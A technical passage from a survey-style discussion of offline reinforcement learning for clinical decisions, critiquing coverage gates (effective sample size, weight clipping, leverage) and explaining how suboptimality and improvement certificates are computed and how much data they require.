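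These studies computed the ESS from whole episodes, whereas Algorithm 2 computes it separately at each step, which is a much easier test to pass. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments at random on each of ten days, the choice has no effect on the patient's next state, and the candidate policy always picks the first treatment. On any one day, about half the rows match the candidate, so 10,000 episodes have a per-step ESS of about 5,000. But only about one episode in 1,024 matches on all ten days, so the whole-episode ESS is about 10. As in the two-day example, the per-step figure is valid only if the state is complete. If it isn't, the whole-episode figure is safer but often too low to be useful. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the proposed policy had a whole-episode ESS of 1.9 on 500 test patients,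 and even a model fitted to the doctors' actions reached only 2.46.

A fixed minimum ESS also differs from a minimum share of the sample. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, reports an ESS of 93.6 from 44,894 patients. That is about half of Steier's minimum, but only about 1/48 of the minimum the study applies, which is the commonly recommended 10% of the sample. An ESS of 1,000 from the same registry would meet Steier's minimum but not the 10% minimum. The fixed number is a better guide to precision, while the share shows how far the candidate policy departs from current practice.

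Even as a guide to precision, the figure of 200 is not based on the operator's tolerance. With mortality around 6%, 200 equally weighted patients give a 95% interval of about ±3.3 percentage points. A tolerance of ε = 2 on the hospital's scale corresponds to one percentage point, and estimating mortality to within ±1 point takes roughly 2,200 patients.

The precision of an estimate also depends on the outcomes, which the ESS formula leaves out. The true effective sample size is the number of rows times the ratio of the unweighted estimate's variance to the weighted estimate's variance. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the steps from this definition to the usual formula and conclude that the approximations are hard to justify. The same weights can give a good estimate of one quantity and a poor estimate of another. In the sepsis study by Liu,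 Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, one policy had a test ESS of 207 and an interval for its value from 7.9 to 41.9. Another had an ESS of 289 and an interval from 83.5 to 89.7. The difference in ESS would make the first interval about 1.2 times as wide as the second, but it was more than five times as wide.

Requiring candidates to pass at every step can cause problems late in an episode. The ESS can't exceed the number of rows, so if only 150 patients are still in hospital on day 8, every candidate fails the gate, including one that copies the doctors exactly.

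### Which policy to test

Steier wants the coverage check to come first, to save computation on problems the data can't support, but the check needs a candidate policy. One solution is to test a provisional policy. There are three others, and they support different conclusions.

| What the operator tests | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A provisional policy | The data cover this policy, but not necessarily the final one | This policy lacks support, but another may have it |
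| Every policy the optimiser could choose | The data cover the final policy, whichever it is | At least one policy lacks support, perhaps a useless one |
| The data alone | The data cover the whole feature space | Some area is thin, perhaps an irrelevant one |
| The final candidate | The data cover the policy up for deployment | That policy lacks support |

A provisional policy could be a treatment guideline or the result of a quick first optimisation. It is most informative when it resembles the policy the optimiser will eventually produce, but the operator can't know in advance whether it does.

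Testing every policy gives the strongest result. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show why it can be necessary. They study single-step decisions and the usual importance-weighted estimate, which counts the reward from actions missing from the data as 0. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1, and a bad policy earns −0.7, of which −0.6 comes from missing actions. Because 0 is the best possible reward, the estimate for the bad policy is also −0.1. More data won't separate the two, and one such policy in the set is enough to mislead the optimiser.

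The drawback is that a large set will almost always contain some policy that lacks support. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) makes the coverage requirement depend on how far a policy's value V falls below the optimal value V★. It divides the squared uncertainty about each policy by the larger of (V★ − V)² and ε², so a policy that falls short by 10ε needs only a hundredth of the coverage of a near-optimal one. But using this as a gate would require at least rough estimates of the shortfalls.

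An operator can instead narrow the set of allowed policies in advance. Sachdeva and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset. Forbidding every unlogged action worked poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. Limiting the total probability that a policy could place on unlogged actions worked well on both datasets.

Checks on the data alone, such as counting how often each action appears in each state, can run before any optimisation. They can find an action that nobody ever took, but they can't show whether a gap matters, because that depends on whether a good policy would go there.

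Testing the final candidate is common in healthcare research. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) trains many policies, then compares their estimated values and ESS. It discards any policy that another beats on both measures, applies a minimum ESS, and picks from the rest. Testing after training wastes some computation on policies that fail, but it protects patients just as well because it still happens before deployment.

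A candidate can pass the coverage gate on data that could never produce a small suboptimality certificate for the second gate. Data that cover a policy can support an estimate of its value, but showing that the policy is near-optimal also requires evidence that no other policy is much better. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that the coverage an algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy is not enough to verify that the policy is near-optimal.

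### Clipping hides the heaviest weights

Suppose a step has 5,000 logged rows. The classifier gives 4,950 of them a weight of 0.5 and the other 50 a weight of 50.5. The weights average 1, as they should. But just over half of the candidate's visits resemble those 50 rows, so the evidence for about half of its behaviour comes from 1% of the data. The ESS is 194, so the gate rejects the candidate.

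Algorithm 2 clips the weights before it computes the ESS, though, and the lower the ceiling, the better the result looks.

| Ceiling w_max | Mean weight | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.000 | 194 |
| 30 | 0.795 | 342 |
| 10 | 0.595 | 1,419 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 4,952 |

The same candidate passes with a ceiling of 30. A ceiling of 30 or lower also makes the percentile test meaningless, because no weight can exceed 30.

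Clipping is legitimate for estimating a policy's value, where it reduces variance but adds some bias. But the operator should compute the diagnostics from the unclipped weights. It also helps to report how many ratios were clipped, as *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* does. For its proposed policy, a ceiling of 20 clipped 47% of the single-step ratios. This percentage isn't enough on its own, because a random policy had less than 1% of its ratios clipped and its ESS was still 1.

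### An action that nobody logged

Suppose that 30% of the candidate's visits go to an action that never appears in the data, and the other 70% are spread exactly like the logged rows. Every logged row then gets a weight of 0.7, so the 99th percentile is also 0.7. The ESS equals the number of rows, because multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change it. The leverage scores don't change either, because they depend only on the logged rows. The candidate passes all three tests, although the data contain no information about 30% of its decisions.

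The mean weight does reveal the gap. It is the sum of μ × (d/μ) over the states and actions in the data, which equals the share of the candidate's visits that the data can represent, 0.7 here. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, for single-step decisions, the expected mean weight plus the candidate's probability of taking an unlogged action equals 1. Algorithm 2 has the weights needed for this check but doesn't perform it.

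A low mean can also come from actions that are merely rare. Suppose one row in 10,000 should have a weight of about 5,000 and all the others 0.5. A sample of 1,000 rows has a 90% chance of containing no heavy row. Every observed weight is then 0.5 and the ESS is 1,000, although the population weights imply an ESS of 0.4. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) analyse the general case in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. The sample needed for an accurate estimate is often close to e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the candidate's distribution differs from that of the data. In the ten-day example this comes to 1,024 episodes. With far fewer, the mean weight will probably be well below 1, and the sample variance may not reveal the problem.

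*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) reports the effect in records of 103 million online advertisements. The system that chose the products in each advertisement could show any available product, so the mean weight should have been 1 for every new policy. For a policy that chose at random, the mean weight was 0.982 with one product per advertisement and 0.931 with two. When there were three or more products and the new policy was very different from the old one, the 99% confidence intervals for the mean did not include 1.

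A low mean indicates inadequate data whichever explanation is right, so an operator can act on it without knowing which. A mean close to 1 is less informative. Its standard error is roughly 1/√ESS, or 0.07 at the minimum ESS of 200, so a 10% gap could easily be mistaken for chance. The worst-case guarantee is far weaker. Under the bound in Sachdeva and colleagues, if the rarest logged action has a probability of 0.01, it takes about 7.4 million rows to be 95% sure that the estimated share is within 0.05 of the truth.

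The check also fails if the software has already rescaled the weights to average 1, as many estimators do. Suppose 33% of the sickest tenth of patients die and 3% of the others do, so overall mortality is 6%. A candidate policy gives the sickest tenth a treatment that no doctor has used and treats everyone else as usual. The sickest patients' records get a weight of 0 and drop out of the estimate. After rescaling, the estimated mortality is 3%, the mean weight is 1 and the ESS is 90% of the sample.

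Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill call this *propensity overfitting* and point out that it can happen unintentionally, because an optimiser can raise the score by avoiding the records of patients who did badly. Holding back validation data doesn't reliably prevent it, because the policy avoids similar patients there too. In their simulator of tumour growth, two methods overestimated their own policies' scores by about 16 points on average, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best one 100. A method restricted to actions logged in nearby states underestimated its policy's score by about 1 point. The simulation had only five runs, and the standard errors on the two overestimates were around 14, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size precisely.

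Operators can guard against this by grouping patients by their characteristics on admission and checking each group's mean weight before rescaling. A policy can change patients' treatment but not who arrives at the hospital, so first-day weights should average 1 within each group.

### A candidate that lives in a corner of the data

Another problem with the 99th percentile is that it misses large weights when they fall on fewer than 1% of the rows. Suppose all of the candidate's visits resemble 0.5% of the logged rows. The other 99.5% have a weight of 0, so the 99th percentile is 0, the best possible result. With 5,000 rows, the candidate fails the ESS test because only 25 rows have any weight. With 50,000 rows, 250 rows have a weight of 200 each, so the ESS is 250 and the candidate passes. Yet its coverage coefficient is still 200, twice the level at which Steier advises abstaining.

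Whether this pass is a mistake depends on how the estimate will be used, since 250 relevant records may be enough for a rough one. But the decision was based on the ESS test alone. Algorithm 2 also computes the largest weight, which would have shown the concentration, but doesn't use it in the pass rule.

The percentile test is weak more generally. The 99th percentile exceeds 30 only if at least 1% of the rows have weights above 30, and these rows must represent at least 30% of the candidate's visits. A candidate can therefore pass even if 29% of its visits go to states and actions that are 1,000 times rarer in the data than in its own visits.

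### Measuring leverage where the candidate goes

The leverage score of a logged row is

τ = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x,

where x is the row's list of d features, X contains the features of all the logged rows at that step, and I is the identity matrix. A score near 0 means that many other rows point in the same direction of feature space, and a score near 1 means that the row stands almost alone.

This test doesn't use the candidate policy, so every candidate gets the same result from the same data. It also can't fail on a dataset of reasonable size. The leverage scores of the logged rows add up to at most d, the number of features. If the 95th percentile is above 0.5, at least 5% of the n rows have scores above 0.5, so the total exceeds 0.025n, which is possible only if n is less than 40d. The diuretic study describes each patient-day with 243 features (d = 243), so the test would pass automatically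 with 9,720 rows or more. The study's training period alone has nearly 30,000 stays.

An operator needs to know the score at the states and actions the candidate would visit, since a low score is expected at the points already in the data. Pessimistic value iteration already uses such scores, penalizing each state and action it evaluates by a multiple of the square root of the leverage score there. The coverage measure in Wagenmaker and Pacchiano likewise combines the data's feature matrix with the average features of the policy under test. That average is suitable for a single overall figure, but scores for individual visits are more useful for deciding what data to collect, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

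With one feature for each state-action pair, a pair with n records has a leverage of 1/(n + λ). If λ = 1 and 30% of the candidate's simulated visits go to an unlogged action, the leverage there is 1. The 95th percentile over the candidate's visits is therefore also 1, and the gate rejects the candidate. Taking the percentile over the candidate's visits would also help the weight test. In the example with 50,000 rows, the 99th percentile would be 200 instead of 0.

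The threshold of 0.5 would have to change as well. With λ = 1, a single record brings the leverage down to 0.5, so requiring 200 records would take a threshold of about 0.005. Leverage also depends on λ. With λ = 10, even an unlogged action has a leverage of only 0.1. When different actions share features, leverage can be low at a dose nobody has given, because the regression fills in the value from doses on either side. That is reasonable only if the effect of the dose is close to linear.

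### Other ways to look for gaps

A more direct check measures the distance from each of the candidate's visits to the nearest logged row. *OTROPE* (2026), which evaluates language models from existing data, divides this distance by the distance to the nearest other sample from the policy under test. A ratio near 1 means the logged data are about as dense there as the policy's own samples. On one collection of chatbot conversations, the ratio was 0.98, and no sample had a ratio above 2. On a second dataset, the samples were further from the logged data, and the value estimates were less accurate.

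This check can detect an unlogged action because it starts from the actions the candidate policy would take. Its result depends on how the operator defines distance. If a row consists of 243 patient measurements and one treatment, two similar patients with opposite treatments will look like close neighbours. The search should cover only logged rows with the same treatment and use a fixed radius. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill rejected using a fixed number of nearest neighbours because some could be very far away and give a false impression of local coverage. Their method allows an action only if the data contain it within a set distance of the current state. An operator can apply the same rule to the logged states without a simulator, which avoids one source of error in Algorithm 2.

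Pareto diagnostics address large weights that the sample may not yet contain. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. With 5,000 rows, it uses the top 212. The fitted shape parameter k̂ describes how slowly the tail decays. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the variance is infinite when k is above 0.5, which makes ordinary weighted estimates unstable. The 2015 method issues a warning when k̂ exceeds 0.7.

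The ESS can't give this warning because it is always at least 1, even when the variance is infinite and the correct value is 0. Elvira and colleagues regard this as a major defect. But the Pareto fit requires unclipped weights, and it can't detect missing support, which can occur even when every weight is 0.7 and there is no tail to fit.

An operator with enough data could replace Algorithm 2's pass rule with checks on the ESS, mean and maximum of the unclipped weights, their mean by patient group, k̂, and leverage or distance at the candidate's visits. These checks would catch all of the examples above in which a treatment is missing or rare. They can't prove that coverage is adequate because, as *OTROPE* notes, no finite sample can formally verify support. An action that doctors never take can produce the same records as one they take once in a million cases.

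### How often the gate is wrong

The suboptimality certificate has a stated failure probability δ, but the coverage gate has no equivalent. Nobody knows how often it passes a candidate with poor coverage or rejects one with good coverage. Steier lists this as an open problem and proposes developing a coverage estimate with a confidence interval, so that the gate can control both error rates. The main obstacle is estimating probability ratios in high dimensions, and researchers don't fully understand how much data this takes.

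The number of tests makes the gate's error rates harder to guess. With ten steps and three tests per step, a candidate has to pass 30 comparisons. If a good candidate had a 2% chance of failing each one by chance, and the failures were independent, the gate would reject it 45% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much lower.

An operator can measure the error rates when a simulator provides the true answers. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) does this on artificial problems for a minimum ESS, expressed as a share of the sample. Very low thresholds excluded no policies. Higher ones excluded some bad policies, but beyond a certain point they excluded too many good ones. The threshold was seldom needed for policies close to the one that produced the data. The best setting therefore depends on the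 problem and the candidate policies, which is a reason to doubt that 200, 30 and 0.5 suit a hospital, a transit operator and a factory equally well.

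## How a suboptimality certificate is computed, and how much data it needs

Steier's second gate requires an upper bound on how far the candidate falls short of the best policy. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced such bounds for a different setting, *online learning*, in which a program repeatedly acts, observes the results and updates its policy. The program must sometimes try actions it knows little about, and its performance can drop sharply when it does. A supervisor sees only the return of each episode, which depends partly on luck, and so can't tell whether the current policy is good.

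### Certificates in online learning

Before each episode k, the program must output the policy it is about to follow, an interval for that policy's value, and a certificate εₖ, which is a limit on the policy's suboptimality. Dann and colleagues call their standard for such programs an *individual policy certificate* (IPOC) bound. It requires two things to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

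1. In every episode, the interval contains the policy's value, and the policy's suboptimality is at most εₖ.
2. The certificates become small. Either their sum over the first T episodes stays below a stated limit for every T, or the number of episodes in which εₖ exceeds ε stays below a stated limit for every ε.

The second condition rules out a program that meets the first by always reporting the largest possible suboptimality, which would be true but useless.

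Because the first condition covers all episodes at once, an operator can watch the certificates, stop at the first one that meets the tolerance, and keep that episode's policy. Many older guarantees for online learning don't allow this. One common kind of PAC bound limits how many episodes use a poor policy, and a bound on *regret* limits the total suboptimality over all episodes, but neither identifies which episodes use a poor policy.

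### Subtracting a lower bound from an upper bound

Off-policy evaluation can produce an interval for one policy's value, but a certificate also needs an upper bound on the value of the best policy, which is unknown. Evaluating every policy is infeasible, since with 60 states, two actions and ten steps there are 2⁶⁰⁰ deterministic policies alone.

Dann and colleagues instead compute a number V⁺ that is at least the best policy's value and a number V⁻ that is at most the current policy's value. Then

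V★ − V(π) ≤ V⁺ − V⁻,

and the right-hand side is the certificate. Many online algorithms already compute V⁺, because they explore by *optimism*: they value each action as highly as the data allow and follow the policy that looks best on that basis. The tabular algorithm in *Policy Certificates*, called ORLC, adds V⁻. Before each episode, it counts how often each action has occurred in each state, n(s, a), and computes the average reward r̂ and the observed frequencies P̂ of the next states. It then works backwards:

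1. Set V⁺ and V⁻ to 0 after the last step.
2. For every state and action at step h, compute an upper and a lower estimate,
 Q⁺ₕ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + P̂V⁺ₕ₊₁ + ψ,
 Q⁻ₕ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + P̂V⁻ₕ₊₁ − ψ,
 where P̂V is the average of V over the observed next states and ψ is a margin for error. Cut both off below 0 and above the largest return still possible.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q⁺.
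4. Use that action's Q⁺ and Q⁻ as V⁺ and V⁻ for the state, and move to the step before.

At the first step, the interval runs from V⁻ to V⁺, and its width is the certificate.

The margin is

ψ = (1 + √12·σ)φ + 45SH²φ² + (1/H)·P̂(V⁺ₕ₊₁ − V⁻ₕ₊₁).

Here φ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and σ is the standard deviation of V⁺ over the next states. An action whose next states have similar values under V⁺ therefore gets a smaller margin.

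The upper bound is the easier one to justify. If V⁺ is high enough at step h + 1, then

Q★ₕ ≤ r̂ + P̂V★ₕ₊₁ + ψ ≤ r̂ + P̂V⁺ₕ₊₁ + ψ.

The first inequality is an ordinary limit on the error of an average, which applies because V★ is a fixed function that doesn't depend on the sample. The same argument fails for the lower bound because the program chose its policy using the same records that it now averages. Limiting the error for all possible value functions at once would fix this, but it would widen the margin by a factor of about √S, or nearly 8 for 60 states. Dann and colleagues instead apply the ordinary limit to V★ and then allow for the difference between V★ and the current policy's value. That difference is at most V⁺ − V⁻ at the next step, which the recursion has already computed. The last term of ψ helps cover it.

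Many such limits have to hold at the same time, so ORLC divides δ into 5SAH + 4SA + 4S²A equal shares, which comes to 35,280 for 60 states, two actions and ten steps. Dividing δ so finely makes the margins less than twice as wide, because they depend on the square root of a logarithm.

### How the certificates behaved in simulations

Dann and colleagues ran their main simulation with a second algorithm, for problems in which each episode comes with a *context*, such as a patient's background. The simulated problem had 10 states, 40 actions and five steps, and the rewards depended on a context of ten numbers. For the first 2 million episodes, four of the ten numbers were nearly always close to zero. Contexts in which those four were not close to zero then became common for another 2 million episodes. The policy's true suboptimality and the certificates both jumped at the change. The correlation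 between the two was 0.94.

A correlation this high shows that the certificate rose and fell with the true shortfall, but not that the two were close in value. A certificate that was always ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1. The size of the certificate matters because a gate compares it with a fixed tolerance.

A second simulation, with a single step, 40 actions and 8 million episodes, gives some evidence on the certificate's level. The correlation was 0.88. Dann and colleagues report that when the certificate exceeded 0.2, the policy was more than 0.2 short of the best in just over 42% of cases. If a supervisor had stepped in each time, as many as 58% of the interventions would have been unnecessary. That rate is tolerable for a warning, but it means a deployment gate would block many good policies, even after millions of episodes of a one-step problem.

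ORLC was also tested on a problem with 100 actions and no context. It occasionally retried a poor action to confirm that it was poor, and the certificates rose when it did. A monitor that only checked for unfamiliar patients would have missed these drops in performance. In problems with 20 states and four actions, ORLC learned faster than two earlier algorithms, and its lead grew when the horizon increased from 10 steps to 50. The likely reason is that the lower bounds help to tighten the upper ones.

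With contexts, the guarantee is weaker because it limits only the sum of the certificates. Dann and colleagues construct a two-action problem in which the algorithm exceeds a given threshold infinitely often. Each certificate also applies to only one context, so a small certificate for today's patient doesn't justify using the policy on tomorrow's patient.

### How many episodes a small certificate takes

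For the tabular algorithm, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the number of episodes in which the certificate exceeds ε is at most of order

(SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε) ln(1/δ),

apart from further logarithms. Any algorithm needs on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes, so the first term can't be improved. (Steier gives H³ instead of H² because the survey lets the transition probabilities change from step to step, whereas ORLC assumes that they stay the same.) Halving ε quadruples the first term. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies the total by less than two, so confidence is much cheaper than accuracy.

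The second term is larger unless ε is below 1/(SH), which is 1/600 for a problem the size of the diuretic study. A tolerance of 2 on the hospital's 200-point scale corresponds to ε = 0.01. The two terms are then 120 million and 720 million, and multiplying their sum by ln(1/0.05) gives about 2.5 billion episodes. The Michigan records contain 36,570 stays, about 70,000 times fewer. A bound that used the fact that the hospital's whole reward comes at the end would be lower, but it is very unlikely to be low enough to close that gap.

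The constants also matter. After a million records of one action in one state, the middle term of ψ is still about 2.7 per step in this problem, where the largest possible return is 10. Dann and colleagues describe the margins in their main text as slightly loose and give tighter ones in an appendix. At a million records, the tighter upper margin is at most 0.03, so the main-text margins are much more than slightly loose. The appendix version is the better choice for computing a certificate.

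A simpler calculation, which considers only a single decision, gives a more optimistic figure. To certify a shortfall of at most 2 points, the upper and lower margins must each be about 1 point. If about 6% of patients die, a standard bound that accounts for variance requires about 40,000 records of each action in each state. In the 2019 records, one of the 60 states had 454 patient-days with the drug, which gives a margin of at least 9 points.

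### What changes when the data are fixed

Steier defines the certificate for a program at episode t of online learning, computed from "the data collected so far", and then requires one for a policy learned offline. The survey doesn't describe how to compute it for the offline case. The backward recursion still works if the lower part is changed to follow the candidate, whatever actions it takes. The upper part still takes the maximum over all actions in each state.

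In the earlier two-day example, the candidate treats everyone on day 1 and only those still ill on day 2, and the log contains 1,000 stays. Suppose the reward is 1 if the patient goes home on day 3 and 0 otherwise. If δ = 0.05 covers both directions of error for all six combinations of state and action, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 240/(2n)) for n records.

| Day | State and action | Records | Estimate | Lower | Upper |
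|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | improved, treat | 53 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 2 | improved, wait | 477 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 2 | ill, treat | 94 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 2 | ill, wait | 376 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 1 | admitted, treat | 100 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 1 | admitted, wait | 900 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

The day-1 estimates and lower bounds assume that the hospital follows the candidate on day 2. The upper bounds assume the best day-2 outcome consistent with that day's records.

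The candidate has the best point estimate of any available policy, but its certificate is 1.00 − 0.58 = 0.42. The data are therefore compatible with another policy sending home 42 more patients in every hundred. With 100 times as many stays in the same proportions, the certificate would fall to 0.05.

Unlike the candidate, ORLC would treat patients who have already improved, because the 53 records of doing so don't rule out a value of 1.00. This policy has a certificate of 0.58, worse than the candidate's. In online learning, the certificate would soon shrink because the program collects data wherever its upper bound is too high. It would treat the next improved patients, and the data would show that treatment doesn't help them, which would lower the bound. A fixed dataset gains no new records, so the certificate wouldn't shrink.

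A pessimistic optimiser picks the policy with the highest lower bound, which here is the candidate. For a given set of bounds, no policy has a smaller certificate, since V⁺ is the same for all of them. Pessimism suits the second gate in this respect. But V⁺ is the optimistic policy's upper bound, and optimism by design favours policies whose paths have little data. The candidate's certificate can therefore stay large for as long as the data are thin along the optimistic policy's path.

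The shortfall guarantee for pessimistic value iteration can't serve as a certificate, because computing a number to compare with ε requires knowing the best policy. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends pessimism to risk-sensitive objectives, but its bound has the same limitation. Such results help us understand when an algorithm will do well.

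### When some actions have no records

Suppose a hospital has a single decision to make, with rewards between 0 and 1. The records contain one action 10,000 times, with a mean reward of 0.70, and none of the others. The candidate takes the recorded action. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound on its value is

0.70 − √(ln(1/0.05)/20,000) ≈ 0.69.

The upper bound on the best value is 1, because the records don't rule out that an untried action always works. The certificate is therefore about 0.31. A million records would reduce it to 0.301, but no number of records of this action can bring it below 0.30.

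The recorded action may well be the best one. But two hospitals can have records with the same distribution and still differ in what their untried actions are worth. Suppose every untried action in the first hospital is worth 0.50, so the candidate's true suboptimality is 0. In the second, one untried action is worth 1, so the candidate's suboptimality is 0.30. A valid certificate has to be at least 0.30 in the second hospital, except with probability δ. Since the records have the same distribution, the same is true of the certificate in the first hospital, whatever algorithm computes it.

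For the diuretic policy, the equivalent floor is all of the remaining mortality. The policy's estimated value is 88.6, and an untried drug could in principle save everyone, for a value of 100. If the hospital counted such a drug among its options, the certificate could not fall below about 11.4, well above the tolerance of 2. The study avoids this problem by allowing only two actions, both of which appear in the records. "The best policy" then means the best rule for choosing between those two actions, and a certificate would not account for anything else the hospital might do.

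The size of a certificate depends on which policies the operator compares the candidate with. Excluding every policy that takes an unlogged action lowers the certificate but also weakens the claim. In the example with one recorded action, only one policy would remain, and it would be the best of its class by default.

Assumptions about how actions resemble one another, such as a linear effect of dose, can also lower the floor. The certificate is then valid only if the assumption holds, and the records can't show whether it holds at a dose nobody has given.

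The upper-minus-lower construction can itself make the certificate larger than necessary. Suppose there is only one untried action, and a policy gives it to 30% of patients at random. If that action is worth 1, the policy earns 0.79 and falls short of the best policy by 0.21. If the action is worth 0, the policy earns 0.49 and falls short of the recorded action's 0.70, again by 0.21. Any value in between gives a smaller shortfall, so the true limit is 0.21, ignoring the estimation error in the 0.70. Upper minus lower gives 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 because it values the untried action at 1 when bounding the best policy and at 0 when bounding this one, though the action can't have both values.

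This policy also has a smaller worst-case shortfall than the recorded action, but few hospitals would want it, because it achieves that by experimenting on 30% of patients and may earn 0.21 less than current practice. A missed improvement and an actual loss add to suboptimality in the same way.

### Finding a good policy without being able to verify it

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano state the untried-action problem in general form. They call an algorithm *verifiable* if it has its own stopping rule and, on every problem in a given class, the policy it returns when it stops is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. In *unverifiable* learning, the algorithm outputs a new policy after each episode, and its sample complexity is the number of episodes after which every policy it outputs is within ε of the best, with the same probability. The algorithm need not detect that it has reached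 this point.

A verifiable learner can need far more data than an unverifiable one. If the expected rewards of all the actions in a one-step problem are within ε of each other, any choice is good enough, so an unverifiable learner needs no data. A verifiable learner still has to try every action often enough to establish that they are all nearly equal.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano then consider A actions, of which the first has a mean reward of 1 and all the others 1 − 3ε. The data contain a great many records of the first action and none of the others. A pessimistic algorithm picks the first action, which is the best. Yet any verifiable algorithm must collect on the order of

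log(1/δ)/ε²

further samples of every other action. A certificate of at most ε is a form of verification, so this applies to every way of computing one.

The example needs one correction, because Wagenmaker and Pacchiano elsewhere limit rewards to between 0 and 1. Under that limit, a mean of 1 is the highest possible, so data on the first action alone would be enough to show that no other action is better. The result makes sense if rewards can exceed 1, or if all the means are lower, say 0.70 and 0.70 − 3ε.

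The number of samples also depends on how good the untried actions are. Suppose the earlier hospital, which has ten actions and has recorded one of them 10,000 times with an average of 0.70, wants a certificate of 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, and if the observed averages match the true means, it needs about 80 records of each of the other nine actions if their means are 0.55, and about 1,400 of each if their means are 0.69. Clearly bad actions can be ruled out with few records, and most of the data is needed for actions that are nearly as good as the best.

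### What data can support a certificate

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano turn the coverage measure described earlier into a condition on the dataset, for linear MDPs. At every step, and for every policy π in a large class,

(uncertainty about π)² / max((V★ − V(π))², ε²) ≤ 1/β,

where β is of order dH⁵ plus a multiple of log(1/δ), apart from logarithms, and d is the number of features. The uncertainty is the length of the policy's average feature vector, measured so that directions with few records count for more. Every policy has to be covered, and those close to the best have to be covered most thoroughly. If the condition holds, along with a minimum amount of data in every direction of feature space, some algorithm can find a near-optimal policy from the fixed dataset and verify it. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano also prove that, in the worst case, data must meet the first requirement up to factors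 of H and logarithms.

This is a much weaker requirement than covering all policies equally well, but it still needs an enormous amount of data. With one feature for each of 120 state-action pairs and ten steps, dH⁵ is 12 million. The minimum in every direction is then about 1.7 billion records of each pair at each step. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano believe that this second requirement comes from their proof method and isn't inherent to the problem. But the first requirement alone gives a similar number at ε = 0.01 for a near-optimal policy that spreads its visits evenly over the 60 states. The algorithm also has to list the policies in its class one by one, which is feasible only for tiny problems. The condition is useful for showing where data are needed, but not for planning how many records to collect.

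Rejecting a bad candidate takes less data than approving a good one. To check whether a particular policy is within ε of the best, an operator needs an accuracy equal to the larger of ε and the policy's true shortfall.

Weaker coverage can stop an optimiser from finding an exactly optimal policy. Wang and colleagues describe a problem with two equally good first actions. The data cover the best path after one of them, but lack the best later action after the other. A pessimistic algorithm may choose the second of these and then make the wrong choice later. Its policy can be suboptimal more than half the time, although the data cover one optimal policy from start to finish. The policy can still be close to optimal.

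A limited trial can sometimes supply data that the log lacks. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano construct a pair of problems in which the first decision leads to one of two states, with three actions in each. In one state, the actions are hard to tell apart, but the logged data contain enough records to do so. In the other, a few tries would reveal the best action, but the logged data cover only one of the three. Using the logged data alone, any algorithm has an expected shortfall on the order of √ε in at least one of the two problems. Without the logged data, it needs on the order of 1/ε² new episodes. Combining logged data with new episodes reduces the number of new episodes needed to about 1/ε^(8/5). For ε = 0.01, that is around 1,600 instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

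Later work supplies parts of an offline certificate. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower confidence bound on value that, as the dataset grows, is the least conservative possible at its confidence level. That bound would serve as V⁻, but the certificate would still need an upper bound on the best policy's value. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the full construction, an optimistic evaluation minus a conservative one, but for a program that can keep collecting data.

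The two gates can therefore give different results on the same records. In the example with 10,000 records of one action, all the candidate's importance weights are 1, its effective sample size is 10,000, and its leverage is close to 0. The data cover this policy perfectly, so it rightly passes every coverage test, including ones stricter than Steier's. The certificate gate then rejects it at any tolerance below 0.30, even if it is the best possible policy. Steier's remedies include changing the optimisation method, which can't help here, and collecting more data, which helps only if the data include the untried actions. A hospital that can't try those actions may have to settle for a weaker certificate, such as the kind *The Certification Exponent* (2026) studies, which shows that the candidate beats current practice.

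## Certifying improvement over the current policy

An operator who can't show that a candidate is close to the best policy can still try to show that it beats the policy now in use, called the *baseline*. An *improvement certificate* is a number L, computed from data, such that

V(π̂) − V(π₀) ≥ L

with probability at least 1 − δ, where π₀ is the baseline. The operator deploys the candidate if L is above 0, or above the smallest gain that would justify the trouble of switching.

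The best policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the data don't have to rule out every alternative. In the earlier two-day example, the candidate is worth 0.84 and the doctors' practice 0.68. With 1,000 stays, the lower bound on the candidate's value was 0.58. With about 2,700 stays in the same proportions, the bound would reach 0.68. If we take the doctors' value as known, a little more data would then let the candidate pass, though the suboptimality certificate would still be about 0.32.

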